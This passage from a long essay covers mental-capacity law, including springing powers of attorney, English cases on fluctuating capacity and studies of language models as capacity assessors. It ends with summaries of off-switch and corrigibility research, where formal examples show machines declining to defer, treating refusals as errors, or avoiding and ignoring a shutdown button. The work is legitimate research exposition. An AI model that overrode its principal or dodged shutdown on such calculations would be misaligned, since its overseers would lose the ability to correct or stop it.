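If incapacity was as common there as Raymont and colleagues estimated for London, about 38 of the 95 patients lacked capacity. Staff assessed only seven patients, so at least 31 of those 38 would have gone unassessed. They presumably accepted what the doctors proposed, and some may have agreed to treatment that they didn't understand and would once have refused.

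Disagreement with a doctor is weak evidence of incapacity, as the ruling in Mrs. Candura's favor illustrates. The habit of questioning capacity when a patient refuses treatment makes sense to a busy doctor, because only a refusal creates a problem he has to solve.

Families can make the same mistake with a springing power. The daughter may first think of asking for a certificate when her mother refuses to move, rather than during the year when her mother signs whatever she gives her, although a dishonest relative could do the most harm during that year. Unpaid bills and repeated payments to strangers are better reasons to ask for an assessment, because they don't depend on whether the mother agrees with her daughter.

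### When the court doubts the evidence

A judge who rejects an expert's opinion on capacity must explain why, but the explanation need not be long. The council in BW's case appealed, arguing that the presumption of capacity and the expert's contrary view both called for fuller reasons. Lieven, the appeal judge, rejected both arguments. A court must give clear and intelligible reasons that cover the principal issues and show why it departed from the expert, and this standard is the same whichever way it decides. She distinguished an earlier case in which a judge had rejected the experts' unanimous view, because BW's case had only one expert, who had left out matters that the Act makes relevant.

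This rule is sensible given how often experts disagree, but it makes the final decision another human judgment that can't be checked against a known right answer. The first judge could identify questions that the psychiatrist had failed to ask, which is a good reason to discount the psychiatrist's opinion but a weaker reason to conclude that BW would have failed to answer them. For that conclusion, the judge relied on earlier assessments and on evidence from carers and BW's sister.

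Assessors usually assume that the person they are assessing is trying their best. In *UK Insurance Ltd v Hassankhail*, a 2026 case reported by 39 Essex Chambers, an insurer alleges that a man injured in a road accident dishonestly presented himself as unable to manage his finances. He had claimed more than £1.8 million for a deputy, whom a court appoints to manage an incapable person's money, and the court approved a £2.5 million settlement in 2022. His deputy reported that he spent his benefits on taxis and pizza and couldn't estimate his outgoings.

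The insurer says phone records show him handling his own money and travel. Within two months of the settlement hearing he brought a family case, asserting that he had capacity to litigate, and within four months of the hearing his doctor declared that he had regained financial capacity. The judge found fraud likely enough to order wide disclosure of documents, but the fraud trial has not taken place. Brain injuries can improve, so his later competence doesn't by itself prove that he lied earlier.

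Many principals have a reason to hide incapacity, though few have a reason to fake it. Someone who has learned to deflect questions with a joke may seem capable during a twenty-minute appointment. Assessors can guard against both hiding and faking by checking evidence from outside the interview, such as phone and bank records. The family members who supply this evidence may have an interest in the result, so the assessor should see the original records and not only the family's summary.

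### Language models as assessors

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to one hospital. Each model read a written summary of the case and the relevant law, then chose one of five outcomes ranging from no guardianship to full guardianship. The study compared these choices with the recommendations of a board of three specialists, not the courts' eventual rulings.

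Agreement with the board was good, with kappas from 0.60 to 0.73. The most accurate model matched the board in 86.3 percent of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched it in 65.8 percent. When the researchers repeated the test a month later, the models gave the same answer at least 94 percent of the time, though this consistency doesn't show that their answers were correct.

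The models were least accurate, at 29.6 percent, on cases under Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code, which lets people who can't manage because of age or illness request guardianship themselves. The models often recommended full guardianship on grounds of mental disorder instead. The summaries didn't include whether the person had made a request, which the law requires. Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnosis and too little to the abilities people had kept. The board may have had a similar tendency, since it recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia.

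The specialists had also already examined each person, and the summaries included findings such as impaired insight and judgment. The models therefore didn't have to detect, for example, that a woman who spoke fluently was contradicting her own bank statement.

Models can agree with one another without agreeing with doctors. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* tested three models on 44 ethics cases, six of which concerned capacity. The models' kappa with one another was 0.73, close to the 0.77 among the physicians on the panel, but each model's kappa with the physicians' consensus was only 0 to 0.32. Adjusting the models raised this to between 0.73 and 0.82. The adjustment brought them closer to this panel's standard, and using a different panel might have led them to a different one.

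If a family or hospital uses a language model to assess capacity, the choice of model could matter as much as the choice of doctor. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) applied 880 raters, built from 11 open models, to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0 percent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5 percent. Raters that flagged the same number of people still disagreed about roughly one person in five. Calibration made the scores depend less on the rater but didn't ensure agreement about individuals. Depression isn't incapacity, but a trial of capacity assessors would also need to distinguish how many people an assessor flags from whether it flags the right ones.

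Other tests bear on whether a model would notice that something was wrong, and whether it would report a delusion or go along with it. In *ChatGPT-4o in delirium recognition*, Alpay, Avci and colleagues (2026) removed explicit references to delirium from 20 published cases, and the model still identified delirium in 70 percent of the cases. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* covers a March 2026 study in which every version of ChatGPT tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to psychotic prompts too often for clinical use.

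*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* acknowledges that capacity has no universal objective standards, but says that language models can consider a vast number of variables. That should help them find patterns in records, but it doesn't establish how much ability a person needs to count as having capacity.

Newer models will probably do better on all these tests, but the tests may leave out the people who matter most. For *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, an August 2026 machine-learning study, three clinicians reviewed the charts of 2,000 emergency visits. The researchers measured accuracy only on cases where all three agreed on whether the patient had capacity. The widow would probably have been among the uncertain cases they excluded.

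### Which triggers can rest on this evidence

When a principal is unconscious or can't express any choice, one doctor's certificate is enough, because hardly anyone would disagree with it. When a principal has early dementia, one certificate is a poor basis for handing over every power in the document, because another experienced doctor might well have refused to sign it. A diagnosis or a middling memory score is weaker evidence still, and should lead to an assessment but not transfer any authority to the agent.

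A better trigger for the widow would name the sale of the house and the ability in doubt. It would require the certifier to compare her answers with her recent conduct, and a second assessor to form a view before reading the first assessor's. When assessors have used stated standards or structured interviews, the kappas for agreement between them have mostly been between about 0.5 and 0.8, which is good enough to justify pausing the sale. Before her daughter sells the house, both assessors should agree, and someone should have asked the widow about the contradictions between her answers and her conduct and recorded her replies.

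None of this research measures how well anyone judges capacity for a real house sale. In the trial planned in *Project DECIDE II* (2025), dementia care managers will assess whether people with dementia can decide about making an advance directive, and recognized experts will then judge the same conversations from recordings. A study of property decisions could use that design with people who still live at home and are about to make a real financial choice. It would keep the uncertain cases and randomly assign assessors to work with or without a written legal standard and with or without bank records. A language model could also judge the recordings.

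The researchers would then follow the participants for six months to see whether they did what they had said they would. This would show whether a good answer in an interview predicts what a person does with her money, and whether seeing her bank records helps an assessor predict this. It still wouldn't provide an independent measure of capacity, since people with capacity can change their minds or act foolishly.

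## What to do when capacity comes and goes

The widow is clearer at ten in the morning than at six in the evening, so a rule about when her daughter may act has to allow for how quickly the widow's capacity changes and whether anyone can see it changing.

### Minutes, days or months

Delirium is confusion that develops over hours or days, often because of an infection, an operation or a drug. It varies within a single day and usually clears after doctors treat the cause. Dementia with Lewy bodies makes attention rise and fall unpredictably over minutes, hours or days. In bipolar disorder, a manic episode normally lasts at least a week and can last for months, and the person may be well for years between episodes. Capacity follows these symptoms only loosely, since a mildly delirious patient may still be able to choose her lunch.

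Distress can take away capacity within minutes. *Oldham Metropolitan Borough Council v KZ & Ors* (Theis, 2024) concerned a deaf man of 20 whose carers estimated that he lost control about twice a day, often only briefly. Local Government Lawyer's *Fluctuating capacity and care planning* describes longer episodes in a man known as MB, whose capacity varied with seizures and anxiety. One expert said his bad periods could last several days.

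Some people's capacity fluctuates for more than one reason. In *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM*, Newton (2019) heard that CDM's changing blood sugar could produce anything from mild impairment to delirium, while her personality disorder meant that emotion overwhelmed her at unpredictable moments. She could also be overwhelmed without showing it.

A doctor can certify that a man with bipolar disorder lacks capacity when a manic episode begins, then reassess him when it ends. But a widow who loses capacity every evening and regains it every morning would need two findings a day, or 730 a year. English judges have tried three ways of avoiding such repeated findings, mostly in cases about people with round-the-clock carers.

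### Judging each decision as it arises

The approach closest to the wording of the Mental Capacity Act is to ask, each time a decision arises, whether the person can make it now. Judge Cohen took this approach in 2018, when CDM's case first came to court. CDM was in her sixties, and her diabetes had already led to the amputation of one leg below the knee. She had gone into hospital 11 times in just over two years. She sometimes accepted insulin and sometimes refused it or said she had already had it.

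According to Mental Health Law Online's *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM [2018] EWCOP 15*, Cohen found that CDM could not decide where to live, but he was not satisfied that she lacked capacity to look after herself day to day. He held that her capacity to make decisions about her diabetes fluctuated, and that she had it when she made appropriate decisions but lacked it when she made "manifestly inappropriate" ones.

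The barrister Lock, in *Fluctuating capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas*, regards this ruling as consistent with the Act because the ruling looks at each decision separately. But it also lets a nurse infer incapacity from a refusal she thinks foolish, which is the outcome test that the Act is supposed to exclude. Cohen could give the nurses little other guidance, because a psychiatrist had told the court that the only way to tell whether CDM was capable at a given moment was to ask whether her decision was reasonable.

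Judging each decision separately also went badly for CDM. In October 2018 an ambulance crew left her at her care home because they judged she had capacity to refuse hospital. By the next day she had been vomiting for two days, could not sit up and was barely responsive. The experts later said the ambulance crews and district nurses did not fully understand her mental health.

When the case came back to court in 2019, Newton changed his approach and held that diabetes care was one "global decision", which CDM could not make. The psychologist Alison Beck had told him that managing diabetes is a series of decisions that have to fit together. Whether CDM should eat a carrot, for example, depends on what she has eaten already, what she will eat later and how much insulin she has had. Newton rejected a compromise proposed by the Official Solicitor, who represented CDM, that would have divided her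 care into diet, testing, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment, with a separate finding on each. Because he had defined the decision so broadly, he could accept that she might sometimes be capable of a single step and still conclude that fluctuation "simply does not arise".

Newton assessed capacity globally in the 2019 ruling, although Lock reads the ruling as a refusal to do so. A global assessment makes good sense for decisions about insulin, because a dose is right or wrong only as part of a plan. It makes less sense for the decision to go to hospital, since a patient who can't plan a week's meals may still understand that she could die if she stays at home. CDM would probably also have failed a test limited to the hospital decision, because Beck found that she did not grasp how close to death she was. But another patient might pass that test and still lose the right to make that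 decision because she failed the global assessment.

Beck also asked, without getting an answer, whether a patient who managed her individual decisions well nine times out of ten would have capacity to manage her diabetes. She would usually have capacity, but the one decision she managed badly could kill her.

### Declaring incapacity in advance

If carers can recognize the bad periods, a court can say beforehand what should happen in them. In *Wakefield v DN* (2019), a judge named Cobb considered a man with severe autism and an anxiety disorder who could usually decide about his home and care, but not during what everyone in the case called meltdowns. DN accepted this himself. Lieven (2023), in *A Local Authority v PG & Ors*, sets out Cobb's order, which had three parts:

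- DN has capacity to decide about his home, care and treatment, except during a meltdown.
- When carers reasonably believe that he is having one, they may follow a care plan attached to the order, which describes the triggers.
- Any restriction must be the minimum necessary for safety, and carers must take reasonable steps to limit his distress and preserve his dignity.

The order protects carers from being sued for restraining DN during a meltdown. It works like a small springing power. People in the room can see the trigger, the authority covers only what the plan describes, and it ends when he calms down, with no certificate needed.

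Theis made a similar order for KZ. An earlier expert had concluded that he lacked capacity in every area, but she had relied on a manager with basic sign language to interpret. A psychologist who specialized in assessing deaf people then saw him three times with proper support. She found that when he was calm, he could decide about his home, his care and contact with his family, but that he could not when he was upset.

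Her advice to the carers provides the most useful test in any of these cases. If KZ announces after an argument that he is leaving, he probably lacks capacity for that decision, but if he calms down, discusses the reasons for and against, and still wants to go, he probably has capacity, however unwise the plan. For major decisions, staff should check over time that he keeps to his view.

The Act lets a court make welfare orders if a person "lacks" capacity, in the present tense, but KZ had it most of the time. His council argued that the word covers somebody who loses capacity every day, unlike a pregnant woman in an earlier case who had capacity and might lose it during labor. Theis made the order. The alternative would have been to treat KZ as incapable all day, which would have been wrong for 15 of his 16 waking hours if each of his two daily episodes lasted half an hour (an invented figure).

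Judges refuse these orders when it is hard to recognize the periods in which a person lacks capacity. Earlier in 2024 Theis had declined to make one for a woman known as P, who dissociated, or became detached from her surroundings. Nobody could say clearly when her dissociation was severe enough to remove her capacity, and the incidents had become rarer. Theis said that a court should first consider whether carers could rely on the Act's general protection for people who reasonably believe that someone lacks capacity. The court should also guard against overriding unwise choices and insist on clear evidence of when capacity will be absent.

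Henke (2025), in *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors*, applied those conditions to AW, an 18-year-old woman with autism and severe trauma who had repeatedly tried to kill herself. An expert had written that an advance declaration could work if her carers had clear criteria and training. After he testified, everyone agreed that he had not described the episodes clearly enough. Henke found that AW had capacity in every relevant area and dismissed the council's application. In a crisis, her carers would have to judge her capacity at the time, with an urgent application to the court as a last resort.

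### Starting from incapacity

Sir Mark Hedley, another judge, thought that some people's capacity is too unstable for either of these methods. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* quotes at length from his 2019 judgment in *Cheshire West v PWK*, about a young man who might be capable when he was relaxed but was often overwhelmed by anxiety. The anxiety had many triggers, and the subject of his car was one of the worst. Hedley doubted whether the Act allowed a court to declare that capacity fluctuates, and he questioned how carers could use such a declaration.

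Hedley looked instead at how PWK managed over time, which lawyers call the longitudinal view. On that view, PWK lacked capacity for all the decisions in dispute, including those about his care, money and car. Hedley approved PWK's care package and the loss of liberty it involved.

Under the long view, "the starting point is incapacity". The person's protection comes from the rules on how others must decide for him, which require them to consider his wishes and whether and when he is likely to regain capacity. Hedley added that the closer PWK was to capacity when a decision was made, the more weight his views should carry.

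Lieven chose to assess capacity over time for PG, a woman of 34 with an intellectual disability, autism and traits of an unstable personality disorder. PG had run into the road, got into strangers' cars and tried to climb out of a moving taxi. She had two carers for 15 hours a day and one for the other nine. Sirens and court hearings could make her panic, and alcohol made some incidents worse.

Her psychologist, who had seen her in these states, said only someone who spoke to her at the time could tell an unwise decision from one she lacked the capacity to make. An assessor would probably meet her when she was calm, but she made her most dangerous decisions when she wasn't. Lieven refused to make an advance declaration because it would be "close to impossible for care workers to operate", a reason Theis later quoted. Lieven did not think either method was better in general. The choice depended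 on how the person lost capacity and how that loss showed.

In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, Cobb (2025) then assessed capacity over the longer term, although he had earlier made the order for DN. The case concerned a 31-year-old woman with an intellectual disability. In June 2023 he had found that she could make most of her own decisions. The council relaxed its restrictions, but her decisions soon went wrong, and by May 2024 the council was back in court.

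Stitch's lawyer proposed an order that she had capacity as long as a compulsory support plan was in place. Cobb refused, because the Act's test is whether a person can decide "for himself", and he did not think somebody who could decide only inside a compulsory structure met it. He held that she lacked capacity to decide about her home and care, "albeit with reservations", because a set of advance declarations would burden her carers too much. But he wanted her support plan to stress that carers should respect the wishes she expressed when she was calm.

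### Signing a paper and running a household

Hedley first set out the long view in 2012, in a case about money. He distinguished a single act, such as making a will or a power of attorney, from managing one's affairs, which goes on indefinitely and can require attention without warning. A person can wait for a good morning to sign a will, but bills, callers and letters from the bank can come at any time, so somebody who can deal with them only on good mornings isn't managing her property.

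On this reasoning, the widow could sign or revoke a power of attorney at ten in the morning even if a court had found that she couldn't manage her money. Accepting an offer for her house is closer to signing a will, because it is one decision and a buyer can usually wait until the next day. But the test in Section 109 is whether she can manage property in general, which encourages whoever signs an American certificate to consider her capacity over time.

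But modern banking can turn some of the continuing task back into single acts. If the bank pays the widow's regular bills automatically and holds every large payment overnight, very little will depend on how she is at six in the evening. An assessor deciding whether she can manage her money should therefore ask what she would still have to do at short notice once someone had set this up for her.

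### Lock's case against the long view

Lock accepts that the long view is practical but argues that the Act doesn't permit it. He says it reverses the presumption of capacity, even though the judge has accepted that PG sometimes has capacity, and that it neglects the material time. An impairment can last for years, but on Lock's reading, nobody else gains authority over a decision unless the person is unable to make it when it arises.

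He also makes two points about the carers. The Act protects them only if they take reasonable steps to find out whether the person lacks capacity for the matter in question, so they seem to need to check each time. And their duty to give weight to PG's wishes does not justify overriding her when she had capacity, because the decision was then hers alone to make.

The judges reply that a right is of little use if nobody can apply it. A care worker who finds PG shouting beside a road can't interview her about the dangers of traffic. If two workers reach different conclusions because one missed the start of the episode, the result protects neither PG's safety nor her freedom.

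That is a good answer for PG at the roadside, but a much weaker one for her decisions at home when she is calm, which the long view also takes from her. The long view also saves carers less work than its supporters suggest. If PWK's wishes count for more the closer he is to capacity, somebody still has to judge how close he is. The long view does, however, make it lawful for a carer to overrule PWK in the mistaken belief that he is incapable.

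The cases of PG and AW are hard to reconcile. In both, carers couldn't reliably tell when the woman had lost capacity. Lieven took that uncertainty as a reason to start from incapacity, while Henke took it as a reason to keep treating AW as capable. The facts did differ, since Lieven thought losing capacity was a fundamental part of how PG presented, and Henke found AW generally capable. But when the evidence is unclear, the presumption of capacity should decide the matter, which favors Henke's approach. A court that assesses capacity over time should at least have evidence that the person is incapable for much of it, or that her bad periods are both dangerous and impossible to recognize.

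Lock's own solution has problems too. He describes a trap in which restrictions keep a person calm, being calm gives her capacity, and having capacity removes the legal basis for the restrictions. As a way out, he suggests that the High Court could use its inherent jurisdiction, a power outside the Act to protect vulnerable adults who do have capacity. Judges have said they should use this power against the person herself only sparingly, if at all. Using it this way would be more honest than calling her incapable when she isn't, but it would also let a court restrict a capable woman for her own safety.

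### What the higher courts have said

The Supreme Court briefly addressed fluctuating capacity in JB's case in 2021. Lord Stephens said that a court ordinarily makes a general, forward-looking assessment at the date of the hearing, and that evidence of fluctuating capacity would be "an appropriate qualification" to it. JB's own capacity did not fluctuate, so the court did not have to decide the point. A qualified finding seems closest to the order for DN, which declares capacity with an exception. But Cobb relied on the forward-looking part of the same passage when he assessed Stitch's capacity over the long term.

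The Court of Appeal could have settled the question when CDM's case reached it in November 2018, but it sent the case back because no judge had yet properly decided her capacity on the evidence. In a 2025 case about a financial complaint, which Henke quotes, the court repeated that capacity depends on the time as well as the issue. This supports Lock's approach, although the court was not choosing between these methods.

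No appellate court appears to have chosen between them by November 2026, although Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipating the reasonableness of responses* describes a "near-continuous stream" of cases on time-specific capacity. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on what counts as a deprivation of liberty, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy has been tracking, may change how often carers need a court order, but it is not about whether somebody with fluctuating capacity may decide for herself.

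### When the agent's authority ends

DN's carers lose their authority when he calms down. A certificate of incapacity does not end automatically when the principal recovers, so the law needs a rule for what happens then.

For medical decisions, a finding of incapacity lapses under the Uniform Law Commission's 2023 Act if the condition that caused the incapacity has gone, or if the professional responsible for the patient's care has good cause to believe the patient has capacity. For example, if a doctor finds the widow incapable because an infection has made her delirious, the law presumes she has capacity again once the infection clears. Either way, nobody can then treat her as incapable without a new finding or a court ruling.

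These rules suit delirium well. They help less with early dementia, because the widow still has the condition on her good mornings. She would have to rely on a professional noticing that she was better, and that professional is seldom with her on those mornings.

Under the Utah Code's *Powers of agent and default surrogate* (2025), an agent's power ends if somebody later finds that the patient has capacity, or if she objects to the finding that she lacks it. The power resumes if her objection fails. When a patient's delirium clears, she is presumed to have capacity again at once, but the rule, read literally, seems to let her agent's power continue until somebody finds that she has capacity or she objects. This should do little harm to a patient who knows that she can object, because under the 2023 Act a directive does not affect a capable person's right to make her own health-care decisions.

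In California, according to Public.Law, a health-care agent's authority ends "on a determination that the principal has recovered capacity", unless the document provides otherwise. If no one records a patient's recovery, the hospital may keep consulting her agent about decisions she could make herself.

Section 109 covers how a springing power over money takes effect but lists no event that stops it. A widow who recovers from delirium can revoke the power, but then she has no agent if she falls ill again. If she doesn't revoke it, her daughter, as agent, keeps full authority alongside her. She can avoid both problems by writing the document so that the power lapses, for example, 60 days after each certificate of incapacity unless the certifier renews it, and restarts with a new certificate. The expiry date also gives a bank something to check, since it can't see whether she has recovered.

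If a widow's capacity changes between morning and evening, an expiry date on her certificate of incapacity doesn't solve the problem. The certificate can't sensibly start and stop every day, so the power of attorney has to specify which of her instructions count.

### The same loan at ten and at six

Suppose the widow lives in England, and her daughter holds a registered power of attorney over her property, which the daughter can already use. At ten in the morning, with her bank statement in front of her, the widow arranges to lend her nephew £5,000, knowing he may not repay it. The money will leave her account the following afternoon. At six that evening, she can't follow the statement, thinks her nephew has already robbed her, and tries to cancel the payment.

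| Approach | Morning: make the loan | Evening: cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each decision as it arises | Her instruction stands | She lacks capacity, so her daughter may decide |
| Advance declaration covering times when she can't follow her statement | Her instruction stands | Her daughter follows the plan, which could be to wait until morning |
| Long view | Her daughter decides, and gives her mother's wish great weight | Her daughter decides, and gives this wish less weight |

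The morning instruction has the better claim because the widow understood her account when she gave it. It would have the same claim if she had decided against the loan. The evening instruction is more prudent, since the nephew may never pay her back, but it rests on her mistaken belief that there was a theft. Under the long view, she loses a decision she was able to make, even if her daughter listens kindly.

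Judging each decision separately works here only if somebody is there to judge. PG had carers with her day and night, but the widow may be alone with a telephone. The advance declaration suits her best, and she doesn't need a court for most of it. She could write into her power of attorney that large payments need two morning instructions a day apart, and that nobody should act on an evening change of mind until she has repeated it. The second morning instruction is based on the advice to KZ's carers to see whether he keeps to his view.

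The time of day is only a rough guide to capacity. This clause will make the widow wait a night for no reason on her good evenings, and she will also have some bad mornings. If she had Lewy body dementia, the time of day might predict very little. Her daughter or the bank could then ask her what is in her account and what the payment is for. Because that takes only a minute, it weakens the argument that nobody can check capacity repeatedly, at least for payments.

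### When mother and daughter give opposite orders

Suppose the daughter dislikes the nephew and tells the bank at noon to stop the loan. Her mother had capacity when she arranged the loan and still has it at noon, so the daughter has no right to stop the payment without her permission. But the daughter could wait until six, when her mother can't follow her bank statement, then ask for permission and get it. That agreement would not be real permission, though it would sound the same to the bank.

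On another evening the widow might try to send £5,000 to a stranger, and her daughter might tell the bank to refuse. This time the bank should follow the daughter's instruction, if her mother lacks capacity at that hour. On both occasions the bank hears from a mother who wants to pay and a daughter who wants to stop her. It can't tell which of them has authority without knowing whether the widow had capacity when she gave the order.

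An American bank's task is no easier, because the mother and daughter can both give instructions once a springing power has taken effect, and section 109 doesn't rank them. Obeying the latest instruction favors whichever woman is more persistent, while always obeying the daughter means that a single certificate has in effect removed the mother's power over her own account.

The bank should hold a disputed payment overnight and ask the widow about it in the morning, without her daughter in the room. If she can explain the payment and still wants it, the bank should make it. If she can't explain it on two mornings in a row, her daughter should decide. The hold delays a capable widow's payment by only a day or two, but the bank must not renew it at the daughter's request, or she could block every payment she disliked by objecting again each afternoon.

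## Formal models of when a machine should defer

Suppose the widow gives authority over her account to an AI agent instead of her daughter, then orders it to cancel a payment that it calculates is good for her. Whether it should obey depends on how likely each of them is to be wrong, and computer scientists have studied that question with small mathematical games since 2016. Most of the games model whether a machine would let a person switch it off, but the switch can stand for any correction, including an order to stop a payment. Some give exact thresholds for deferring, though their assumptions only partly fit the widow's case.

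### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine whose goal is to do what is best for a human, although it isn't sure what that is. It has one action in mind, such as accepting an offer for the widow's house. The action is worth some amount U to her, which may be negative. She knows U, and the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options:

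- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

Suppose she is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then yields the gain from a good action and avoids the loss from a bad one. Acting at once yields the same gain but risks the loss, and switching off gives up the gain. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss. This holds even if the machine assigns 99 percent probability to the action being good, because asking carries no penalty and her answer is always right.

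The result depends on her answer being evidence about U. If lightning might hit the switch, a strike would give the machine no information about U, so the machine does better to protect itself. A machine that treats the widow's evening orders as random likewise has no reason to wait for them.

### A human who makes mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives the wrong answer with some probability, which makes the threshold easy to calculate. In an invented example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.

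Now let the machine defer to a human who errs at rate e. If the action is good, she allows it with probability 1 − e. If it is bad, she allows it by mistake with probability e. Deferring therefore yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 as long as e, the human's error rate, is below 0.4. The machine should defer even to a human who is wrong 39 percent of the time, because its own best guess is wrong 40 percent of the time.

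| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defer if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |

If the gains and losses are equal, the machine should defer only when the human is more likely to be right than it is. A machine that is 95 percent confident should therefore defer only if the human's error rate is below 5 percent. Designers of systems that divide cases between people and software use much the same rule. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains *learning to defer* as passing a case to the human when her chance of being right on it is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

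Unequal stakes change how often a person can err before the machine should stop deferring to her, as they do when a human agent decides whether to intervene. Suppose a good sale gains the widow 10, a bad one costs her 100, and the machine is 95 percent confident that the sale is good. Its expected gain for her is 4.5 if it acts and 9.5 − 14.5e if it defers, where e is the probability that she errs, so it should defer if she errs less than about 34 percent of the time. A large possible loss is therefore a reason to ask even a fairly unreliable person, provided that she errs no more often when the action is bad.

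### Why overconfidence ends deference too soon

The calculation uses the machine's own confidence, which may be wrong. Suppose the machine thinks its action has a 95 percent chance of being good, but the true figure is 60 percent, and the widow errs 20 percent of the time. Her error rate is above the machine's limit of 5 percent, so it acts without her and earns 2 on average. Deferring would have earned 4. If it had known the true figure, it would have set the limit at 40 percent and asked her.

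An overconfident machine also overestimates how often the widow errs. In this example she stops 44 percent of its proposals: 12 percent by mistake (0.6 × 0.2) and 32 percent correctly (0.4 × 0.8). If the machine treats it as certain that 95 percent of its proposals are good, it can match that refusal rate only by setting her error rate at about 43 percent, more than twice the true rate. It therefore treats her correct refusals as evidence of poor judgment. The doctors who questioned Mrs. Candura's competence only after she refused surgery could have made the same mistake.

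Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might ever be wrong. They accept that refusing to defer is sometimes correct. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch.

They use a different model of error, in which people make more mistakes when little depends on the answer. If the machine's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

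σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's true value, U, and c is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine's uncertainty (σ²) strengthens the case for deferring, but only in proportion to how well her answers follow U. If the machine has a strong opinion about the action (a large |μ|), the case for deferring is weaker.

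In simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra doubt made it defer more but reduced its value, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem of when a machine should defer by making it doubt everything. An AI agent that asks a widow about every gas bill is safe in that it defers to her, but it saves her little work.

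### Learning from orders

In the original game, the machine's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a machine that has to learn what a human wants from a series of orders, some of them mistaken. They prove that a machine with an accurate model of the human does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the human isn't perfectly rational. As the machine learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. People who make more mistakes eventually benefit more, but the benefit takes longer to arrive because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

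This seems to favour an independent machine for a principal who is losing capacity, but the proof assumes that the machine's model of her is right. Milli and colleagues simulated cases where the model was wrong. The simulations had ten possible actions, and the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Machines obeyed too little when their models lacked some of those features, and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. When the models included irrelevant features instead, the machines obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

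An AI agent might, for example, model the widow's housing choices by price and safety but omit her wish to live near her sister. When she refuses a high offer because the new flat is across the country, the agent can explain the refusal only as an error. If its model also covered distance from family, it could recognise the refusal as a preference, even if the model included a dozen things she doesn't care about. Designers should therefore include too many possible reasons for an order rather than too few.

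Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether the machine's model is missing something. The machine obeys the first ten orders whatever it calculates. For each one, it checks whether its model, fitted to that order alone, would have recommended the same action. A good model can nearly always be fitted to a single order, so repeated failures suggest that a feature is missing. The machine should then doubt its model before doubting the human, and go on obeying. The test works with a simple learning method that picks the preferences that best explain the orders. That method also chose the same actions when the machine had the wrong error rate for the human, whereas the theoretically optimal method did not.

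They advise building machines that will eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

### A fault the machine can't detect

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results protect people only from mistakes the designers anticipated. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine defers because it is uncertain, and it can be uncertain only about possibilities its programmers included.

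His counterexample is a machine with a 10 percent chance of having a plus sign in its reward function where there should be a minus. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it always chooses that action, however much it learns about her. In 5 percent of cases she loses 50, which lowers her average outcome by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders she gives.

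Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine sees no benefit in obeying it. Carey then tries several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the machine to shut down when told to | The human can get an average of 0.9 |
| The same, but the machine can avoid situations where the button works | The faulty machine avoids them, and the average is negative again |
| Pay the machine a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it is working properly, and achieves nothing |
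| Pay it exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down | This works if avoiding the button costs it slightly, and fails if it gains slightly |

Carey also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose a machine's software records two different actions as the same one. The machine observes the human choose the better action ten times, calculates that it predicted every choice correctly, and from then on performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the machine will ignore every later order to shut down.

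Carey chose the faults in these examples to make his point, so they prove that such failures are possible but not that they are common. But a shutdown order matters most when something else has already gone wrong, so a guarantee that requires everything else to work is of little use. Carey wants a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the machine's goals and beliefs are wrong, and that the machine has no incentive to remove. For the widow, the equivalent would be a stop command that her bank carries out without asking the AI agent whether she has capacity.

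### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to her decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption and finds that a machine should sometimes act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

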